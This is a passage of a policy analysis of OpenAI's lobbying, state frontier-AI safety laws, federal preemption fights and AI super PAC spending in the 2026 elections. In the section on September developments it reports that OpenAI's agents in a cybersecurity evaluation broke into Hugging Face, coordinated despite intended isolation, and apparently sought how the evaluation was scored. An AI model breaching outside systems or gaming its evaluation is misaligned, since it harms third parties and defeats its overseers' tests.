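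OpenAI doesn't want that route to require data on every disease, which it calls "neither feasible nor necessary". It is right that no company could run a trial for each of the thousands of conditions a chatbot might discuss. But the asthma case shows that good average results can hide a dangerous weakness, so the FDA should at least require separate results for common emergencies.

States decide who may practice medicine by licensing people. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over AI that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, while Utah began a pilot in January 2026 in which Doctronic's AI renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. OpenAI's April blueprint, *Keeping Patients First* (2026), asks for more pilots like Utah's, with time limits and regulators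 who can stop them. It also supports a ban on AI posing as a licensed clinician.

The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. A medical record generally loses that protection when a patient uploads it to a consumer chatbot. The patient then depends on the company's promises, general consumer protection law and a few state laws, such as Washington's. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill in November 2025 to extend similar protections to health apps, but it doesn't appear to have become law. OpenAI says that companies "should also apply strong protections", including encryption, but doesn't ask Congress to require them. It is more specific about the rules it wants so that patients can move their records into AI tools more easily.

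Liability is the least settled of the four. Patients can sue a negligent doctor for malpractice, but someone harmed by a chatbot would probably have to argue that the product was defective or the company careless, and courts have decided little about how either argument applies to chatbots. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) cites a report of one such lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice brought a man "to brink of death". OpenAI's blueprint says human practitioners should remain "ultimately responsible" for diagnosis and treatment. That works when a clinician is using the AI, but the blueprint proposes no liability rule for the situation Lehane describes, in which a family uses ChatGPT at night without a practitioner.

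### Costs and the insurance fight

The US spent about $5.3 trillion on health in 2024, or roughly $15,600 a person, according to the federal government. AI could plausibly lower spending in several categories that together make up about three-quarters of the total.

| Part of spending | Approximate share | How AI could lower it | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 31% | Less paperwork, fewer avoidable admissions | Most of the cost is staff, buildings and equipment |
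| Doctors and clinics | 21% | Faster notes, fewer visits for simple questions | Doctors may fill the time with more visits |
| Drugs from pharmacies | 9% | Cheaper research | Patents let companies charge far more than a drug costs to make |
| Insurers' overhead and government administration | 7% | Automatic claims and enrollment | Hospitals can use AI to bill more, and insurers to deny more |
| Nursing homes and home care | 7% | Better scheduling and monitoring | Patients need physical help |

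The model in the Kenyan trial cost only about four cents a patient, but saving time with AI doesn't automatically reduce spending. OpenAI's blueprint describes a pilot at the hospital chain AdventHealth, where AI cut the paperwork for each follow-up call from 10–20 minutes to about five. Staff then made 12 to 14 calls a day, up from about eight. This probably benefited patients, but it didn't reduce the hospital's payroll.

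In 2023, Nikhil Sahni and colleagues estimated that wider use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending. A 10% saving would be about $530 billion a year. But health spending grew about 7% in 2024, and at that rate it would return to its previous level in about a year and a half.

A larger saving wouldn't settle the argument over insurance either, which is mostly about who pays for people who are very sick. About 5% of Americans account for roughly half of all health spending, or around $156,000 each per year. If AI cut every cost in half, their care would still cost around $78,000 each. Few families could pay that, so the country would still have to decide how to split the cost among taxpayers, employers and patients.

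OpenAI's blueprint is more careful than Lehane. It "does not attempt to resolve every longstanding debate in healthcare policy", and it proposes pilots in Medicare, Medicaid and public hospitals to find out whether AI lowers costs, with published results, a promise that a candidate could defend much more easily than Lehane's.

### Requests to the White House science office

A month before the essay, OpenAI made detailed proposals on science in *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025), a letter to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI asked for training in AI skills, access to data, more computing infrastructure, and large-scale access to frontier models for scientists.

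The most original request is for a "National Frontier AI Access Allocation", which would give researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits access to AI the way astronomers get telescope time. Park also asked Congress to establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data that has run as a pilot since 2024, and asked agencies to release more data in a form AI can use. As evidence of what models can do, the letter cites a lab experiment in which GPT-5 helped design a cloning method that was 79 times more efficient.

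Scientists would probably put the allocation to good use, but it would make the government a large customer of OpenAI and its competitors, and Park doesn't estimate the cost. The shared computing pool is the safer public investment, because researchers could use it to run freely available models or build their own.

Better access to AI won't bring patients new drugs quickly unless testing speeds up too. OpenAI's January health report warns that without modern labs and clinical trials, medical breakthroughs will "remain stuck on screens". It suggests using AI to match patients to trials and letting more patients take part remotely. Lehane could have given candidates either idea, and both are easier to explain to voters than a new cost structure for American medicine.

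## AI safety law and the single national standard

In his January essay, Lehane mentions general AI safety law only when he asks for children's protections to be part of "a single national overall AI safety standard". He doesn't describe the rest of the standard, and he doesn't mention catastrophic accidents, testing new models or losing control of an AI system anywhere in the essay.

Leaving these out may have been good campaign advice. But because of the word "single", a candidate who repeated the line would have taken a side in the main fight over AI in Congress.

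### What would happen to state laws

When Congress regulates something that states already regulate, it can leave their laws in place or override them, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. For example, if Congress gave AI companies 15 days to report a dangerous incident, a state could still require a report within three days under a floor, but not under a ceiling. Lehane's standard would presumably be a ceiling, because if states could add to the national rule, requirements would soon differ from state to state.

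A strong national standard would protect people in the many states that have no AI safety law, but a weak one that states couldn't exceed would mostly take protection away from people in the few that do. Lehane doesn't say what the standard must include at a minimum, so a candidate couldn't tell voters which to expect.

Preemption had failed in Congress twice in the seven months before the essay. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. That December, Republican leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold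 federal money. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed an AI safety law little more than a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted.

Trump's order exempted child safety laws from the preemption he wanted Congress to pass. The White House kept a similar exception in its March 2026 framework, which would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws that protect children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Taken literally, Lehane's sentence would override more state law on children than Trump's plan would. Lehane probably didn't intend that, since OpenAI had agreed to a California ballot measure on children's safety ten days earlier.

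The idea also became harder to win support for during the campaign. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (September 2026), the congressional candidate Tom Perriello compared it to the trade agreement that many voters blame for lost factory jobs. Lehane had warned candidates about that kind of resentment when he wrote about the China shock.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

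By July 2026 three states had passed safety laws for frontier models, all built on the same template. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes their shared requirements. The laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, several times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

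These laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. The definition applies only if an AI model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing without supervision a serious crime such as a cyberattack, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
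|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

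California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The fines are small. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Under SB 1119, California's law on children's chatbots, a company would face the same maximum for an intentional violation affecting only 200 children. The frontier laws depend more on publicity and the rule against false statements about safety than on fines.

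### OpenAI's position on each law

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the template's stricter predecessor. That bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should handle the national security risks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Legislative staff at the California State Assembly described its replacement, SB 53, as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

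An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis. That requirement had been removed by the time Newsom signed the bill, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) dates to 29 September 2025. OpenAI, which hadn't asked for the audits, asked Newsom in an August 2025 letter to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice.

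New York's law changed more. Legislators passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Like SB 1047, it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Hochul signed it in December, she complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and announced a deal to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, attributes much of this to OpenAI's pressure on Hochul.

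OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its yearly audits, while legislators were still considering it. Anthropic also supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. A few weeks later, in its June policy agenda, OpenAI backed all three laws as models. By September, Lehane was writing that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That is a fair description of its position after they became law, but it omits the earlier lobbying.

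### Reverse federalism

Lehane's name for this strategy is "reverse federalism". He explained it in May in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, and with the details he and OpenAI added later, it works like this:

1. OpenAI accepts that large Democratic states are going to regulate AI, and lobbies over the content. Lehane said the question was never whether they would regulate but "what kind" of regulation they would choose.
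2. One state passes a law that AI companies can live with. Lehane called governors "incredibly important" here, because they decide what to sign and worry about losing AI business.
3. Other large states copy the law.
4. Companies follow the shared rules everywhere, because they sell the same model in every state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).
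5. Congress copies the rules into federal law.
6. The federal law then overrides the state laws it came from.

Lehane's description stops at the fifth step. The last step is in OpenAI's June agenda, which supports preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework exists. This repeats the call for a single national standard, but by June OpenAI had made preemption conditional on that framework and had at least outlined what it should contain.

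The state laws provide for the fifth step by letting a company comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, if the state approves that standard. Illinois will approve a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois law. This gives Congress some reason to include audits, but Congress could still override the Illinois condition along with the rest of the law.

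Lehane modeled the plan on data privacy, where technology companies got nearly identical laws through many statehouses and Congress never passed its own. Privacy advocates mostly saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because people couldn't sue over violations. The Illinois AI law doesn't let individuals sue either. The privacy precedent suggests that the strategy can stall after the fourth step and still leave the industry fairly comfortable.

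Lawyers disagree about how far the states have converged. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws are effectively a national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them an "emerging patchwork". A third legal guide, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), treats New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California. The differences so far mostly make the later laws stricter, which is not what a company would want from states copying each other's laws. But the early laws were mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the toughest state bills had failed and that those that passed mirrored what companies were already doing.

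The strategy also needs Republican states. Lehane expects their laws to focus more on children, and Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that OpenAI hired a former aide to Georgia's Republican House speaker to work on the Southeast. The company also hired Jessica Schumer to work on the Northeast. She was chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader.

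### What changed by September

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part and had coordinated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

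On 9 September, Lehane published an essay under OpenAI's name calling for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", meaning rules that get stricter as models become capable of more dangerous things. He wanted the rules to apply only to the few companies with the most capable models, and not to be used to restrict freely downloadable models. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned.

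Lehane also wrote that the industry and governments need shared standards for "when development should slow or stop". In January, he had told candidates to run against people who want "to slow or stop AI". The two passages are compatible if the January one refers to a general policy and the later one to an emergency measure. But a candidate who had used Lehane's January speech would have spent the year attacking an idea that OpenAI endorsed eight weeks before the election.

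OpenAI already held most of its September position in June, when it asked Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models. In September it added a willingness to slow down, support for several more California bills, and much greater urgency.

Lehane's main reason was the speed of AI progress. He cited the abilities of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and evidence that AI was starting to accelerate AI research. He also cited an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urging "extreme caution" about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people directing them. Lehane said this isn't happening yet and that companies shouldn't attempt it until they can do it safely. He also made the commercial and political argument that the US won't benefit from leading in AI if people don't trust it enough to use it.

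One of Lehane's requests closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, though he doesn't mention it. He wants a law requiring a company to notify the victim promptly when its model gets past another organization's security without permission and reaches protected systems or confidential information. California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force in July, might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an incident under the state laws generally has to involve actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control.

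The promise to slow down is much vaguer. Lehane gives no test result or level of ability that would trigger a slowdown, and until governments set one, OpenAI decides when to slow down under its own safety framework. He says safety should come first if it conflicts with faster progress. That principle is clear, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had broken it.

### Congress at the end of 2026

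Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December. The most detailed proposal was the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would put much of the state template into federal law and add licensed auditors, who would check the largest developers every six months. In return, it would block states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

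The draft requires more frequent audits than Illinois does, but it gives companies 15 days to report incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. Its preemption clause is hard to apply. States could still regulate how companies offer a chatbot to the public, but a rule on what the chatbot may say to children might require the company to train it differently. A court would then have to decide whether the rule regulates development.

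Few people were satisfied with the draft. One safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, joked that it was a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

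In September, senators were considering a tougher draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By the end of that month, bipartisan talks between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz saying any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also attributed the delay to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

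Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, and AI safety became an issue in their contest for Senate majority leader. In a letter released on 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two contenders, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to have a plan for their first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested outside evaluation of models, a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, and a select committee on AI. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) places the committee idea within a wider Democratic debate about how to regulate quickly. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

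On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) still described these as goals for the next Congress. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal safety law in 2027 will therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Preemption is the concession Republicans have wanted most consistently.

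### Papers and legislatures

Critics accuse OpenAI of proposing rules in its papers and opposing them in legislatures. Their best example is SB 1047, a California bill that included audits. OpenAI fought it in 2024, a year after Altman asked Congress for licensing and independent audits. The bill contained much else, so this doesn't prove that the company was against audits. OpenAI could also say that it had asked for a federal law, not a state one. But no federal bill was close to passing in 2024, so insisting on one meant having no law for some time.

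The subpoenas did more damage to OpenAI's reputation. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Calvin. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of the company had received subpoenas. Encode was one of the groups behind SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private communications about the bill, and he accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate opponents.

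In a public reply that October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a court brief on Musk's side and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. Calvin said Musk was not funding it. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for supportive briefs, but that hardly explains a demand for messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

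The April 2026 industrial policy paper prompted the same complaint. In Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argues that ideas this large need years of political effort, and that publishing them without it mainly makes a company look responsible. He wanted the industry to put its lobbying skill and money behind the ideas. Calvin praised the paper's ideas on auditing and incident reporting, but objected that a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president was attacking Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act.

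OpenAI generally replies that it believes in regulation and prefers it at the federal level. Lehane told Politico that government has "a really important role to play" and that its involvement gives the public confidence. In September he wrote that OpenAI was supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before, after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". Newsom's office denies that OpenAI wrote California's policy, saying that no single stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions.

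Calvin was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois. He had expected it to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. He called the move "a deliberate reset" after earlier lobbying that had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard". His opinion carries some weight because he had good reason to distrust OpenAI.

### A change of mind or a change of tactics

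The distinction matters to legislators because a company that has changed tactics may change them back when public pressure eases. Most of the evidence so far fits either explanation. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted the endorsement. Also in May, Lehane openly described state safety laws as a way to shape regulation that was coming anyway and to calm public opposition to AI. That is hard to see as anything but tactics, although people sometimes adopt a good policy for tactical reasons and then keep it.

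In September, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026), OpenAI asked California to toughen a law it had once fought. That would be odd if its only aim were to limit regulation. Stan's explanation is that OpenAI cares less about whether states or Congress make the rules than about "who holds the pen". That would account for its lobbying of governors, its endorsements and its federal blueprint. Wanting to write the rules would also be consistent with a sincere wish for safety, since people who believe they know how to make AI safe usually want to write them.

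Private lobbying would be better evidence than public endorsements. Much of the change to New York's law came after the legislature had voted, in private negotiations with the governor. If OpenAI published every amendment it requested, as it published its letter on SB 1119, anyone could check whether it had asked for stronger or weaker rules. Its endorsements of California's September bills are weak evidence because it formally endorsed them only after the legislature had passed them, though they may have helped, since it was still uncertain whether Newsom would sign.

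OpenAI's response to a weak federal bill that overrode the Illinois audits would be more revealing. It would support the bill if it had only changed tactics, since it would get the single standard Lehane asked for in January, but would oppose it or insist on keeping the audits if it had changed its mind. Van Hollen's plan offers a similar test with a stricter proposal. OpenAI already accepts independent assessment, but the state laws it has supported create little new liability for catastrophic harm, so its response to the prospect of being sued for damage its models cause will be more informative than another endorsement of audits.

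## Election spending and what candidates did with the advice

In January, Lehane wrote that "a growing number of candidates" had asked him what an AI agenda should look like. He didn't name them, and there is no clear case of a candidate in either party adopting his agenda. The $147,000 target, the one-third public stake and the phrase "Fair Chance Agenda" would be easy to recognize in a speech, but none became part of the campaign. Some candidates may have used his advice without saying so.

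The overlap between candidates' positions and Lehane's advice doesn't show that he influenced them. Republican candidates talked a lot about beating China, according to PBS, but Trump's AI plan had included that argument six months before Lehane made it. Candidates of both parties demanded that data centers pay for their own power, but Democrats had already campaigned on that in November 2025. The results that month were one of Lehane's reasons for writing the essay, so he may have learned more from the candidates than they learned from him.

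It is much easier to trace the money that people close to OpenAI put into the election.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry and defeat those who weren't. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million in backing and would support Democrats and Republicans in state and federal races. It wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Its model was Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Lehane had set up.

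Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto, once Chuck Schumer's press secretary, run the pro-AI super PAC. They send money to one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that a single filing showed payments of $10 million to each. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors.

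The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million, which they and OpenAI say was a personal donation. Other backers include the AI search company Perplexity; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; and Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor.

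Published fundraising totals for the group vary a lot. Lapowsky gave $125 million for 2025 alone, while Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported "more than $75 million" in June 2026. The larger figure probably includes pledges. According to Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026), the Brockmans had promised $50 million, and half of that never arrived.

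Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported from federal filings, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. Its general election spending then rose from $7.4 million on 26 October to about $10 million by the end, so the total was probably at least $31 million. It had just over $20 million left. The filings don't always show where the money ended up. The Intercept found that the group had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

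Brockman's donation caused trouble inside OpenAI, where employees pressed Lehane about the PAC at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June, OpenAI said it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate and that "no outside political group" speaks for it. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Brockman backed out of giving the second $25 million in September, under pressure from staff. Leading the Future received no new donations from July through September, and a man who works for Conway said Conway regretted giving. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

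### Lehane's role

Everyone agrees that Lehane helped the PAC at the start. OpenAI says the PAC's organizers consulted him in 2025 and that he has no current involvement. Lehane told WIRED he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". He told another outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

Other accounts give him a larger role. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people considered him a force behind the PAC's lobbying, and Lapowsky cites a report in The Information that he informally advised the PAC. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, people in AI policy circles think he picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor the PAC denied this when Transformer asked.

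Transformer also obtained a text message from May in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote that four entities were funding his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both say that the company gave nothing. Leamer most likely thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, since Brockman funded Leading the Future, which funds Leamer's group. If someone inside the operation didn't distinguish Brockman's money from OpenAI's, few politicians affected by the spending would have.

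In the January essay, Lehane told candidates to reject people who would leave AI to the market. Two months earlier, a PAC he had helped create had promised to spend millions against a Democrat for passing a safety law. None of this proves that Lehane directed any spending, but it does make the essay harder to take at face value.

### The groups on the other side

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah. Its structure resembles its rival's, with a nonprofit called Public First Action, a bipartisan super PAC, and a separate super PAC for each party.

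Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the super PAC $1 million. Much of the super PAC's other money that spring came from Anthropic executives and employees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. But if that money pays for the nonprofit's research and lobbying, the nonprofit can put more of its other donations into campaigns.

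Leading the Future and Public First, the network created to oppose it, spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had spent about $23.5 million by late June, so Public First probably spent around $27 million.

Smaller groups joined Public First's side during the year:

- Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $1.2 million by mid-October against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.
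- Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending that month.
- You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds, backed Democrats who favor AI regulation.

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on House and Senate races, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That figure excludes state races, on which super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend another $65 million. State legislators have passed most of the AI laws so far.

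### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Alex Bores worked in technology for nearly a decade before he won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier models, and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026), he recalls learning by phone on 16 November 2025 that Leading the Future had made him its top target and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the group raised that to at least $10 million. Bores says the group's founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

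The ads against Bores were about immigration, accusing him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had once worked at Palantir, a contractor for the immigration agency. Bores says he quit over that contract. Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, helped pay for the ads. The PAC presumably judged that Democratic voters in Manhattan wouldn't turn against someone for regulating AI. It made a similar choice in Texas, where The Texas Tribune found AI super PACs with generic names running ads that never mentioned AI.

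Bores made the attack a reason to vote for him. He argued that if he won, other politicians would see that they could regulate AI and survive the spending, and that if he lost, they would avoid the subject.

Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him by Stan's count, or closer to $13 million if Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks is right. He finished second in the Democratic primary on 23 June, behind Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember.

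Bores lost the primary even though his side spent more, but some of his allies concluded that the industry's money beat him. Nobody knows whether he would have won without the ads, or would have come in third without the attention they brought him. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Even a large number of races would be hard to interpret, because PACs spend most where they expect a close result or a useful victory. This race can show only that, in one unusually wealthy and Democratic district, $8 million against Bores was not enough to make supporting AI regulation fatal, and $15 million for him was not enough to make it unbeatable.

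Leading the Future's spending achieved very little in policy terms. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The PAC itself went on to endorse the RAISE Act.

It may have had more success frightening other candidates, which was the point of announcing the $10 million so early. Bores wrote in June that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to stay away from AI. *AI Is a Kitchen-Table Issue* (Lehmann, 2026) reports that party consultants were still warning Democrats in September not to anger AI donors. But many candidates ignored them, as the large number of data center ads that autumn shows.

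### Wins, losses and safe seats

Leading the Future had backed candidates in nearly 30 races by the time Bores lost, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its power, however, because it can choose candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the races in which they were the favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%). Only the competitive races are of much use in judging whether the money helped.

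Leading the Future also shifted its spending toward safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending makes more sense as a way to befriend a congressman who was likely to be re-elected than as an attempt to prevent regulation.

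The big exception was South Carolina, where PACs linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, supporting the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. The table gives some of the other results that White (2026) collected the morning after the vote in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

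| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Over $4 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Don Davis (D) won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
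| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

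Democrats won six of these seven races, including one against a Republican whom the pro-regulation network had supported, so party explains the results better than AI money does. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million to help Republicans and $11 million to help Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). That split was unlucky in 2026, but the same spending might have looked like a good choice in a strong Republican year.

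### What candidates offered instead

Among AI questions, the parties differed most clearly on data centers. Rouhandeh describes a Newsweek scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers, and Democrats averaged 1.97.

Trump set the Republican position in September when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Republican candidates then had to defend the AI race with China while promising to protect their voters from higher electricity bills.

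Democrats disagreed among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, appointed an AI policy panel, which Lehmann, a left-wing columnist, dismissed as mostly people who speak for the industry. El-Sayed went much further in Michigan. Three weeks before the election, he called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed banning both superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement. This is close to what Lehane had told candidates to run against, but El-Sayed won a Senate seat in a swing state. He might have won without taking this position, but it evidently didn't prevent him from winning.

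Activists tried to push more Democrats in that direction. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that a coalition of progressive groups led by Guardrails Action told politicians in October to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition". Over the summer, the Guardrails team had argued in Common Dreams that Bores's defeat should be "a rallying cry, not a cautionary tale".

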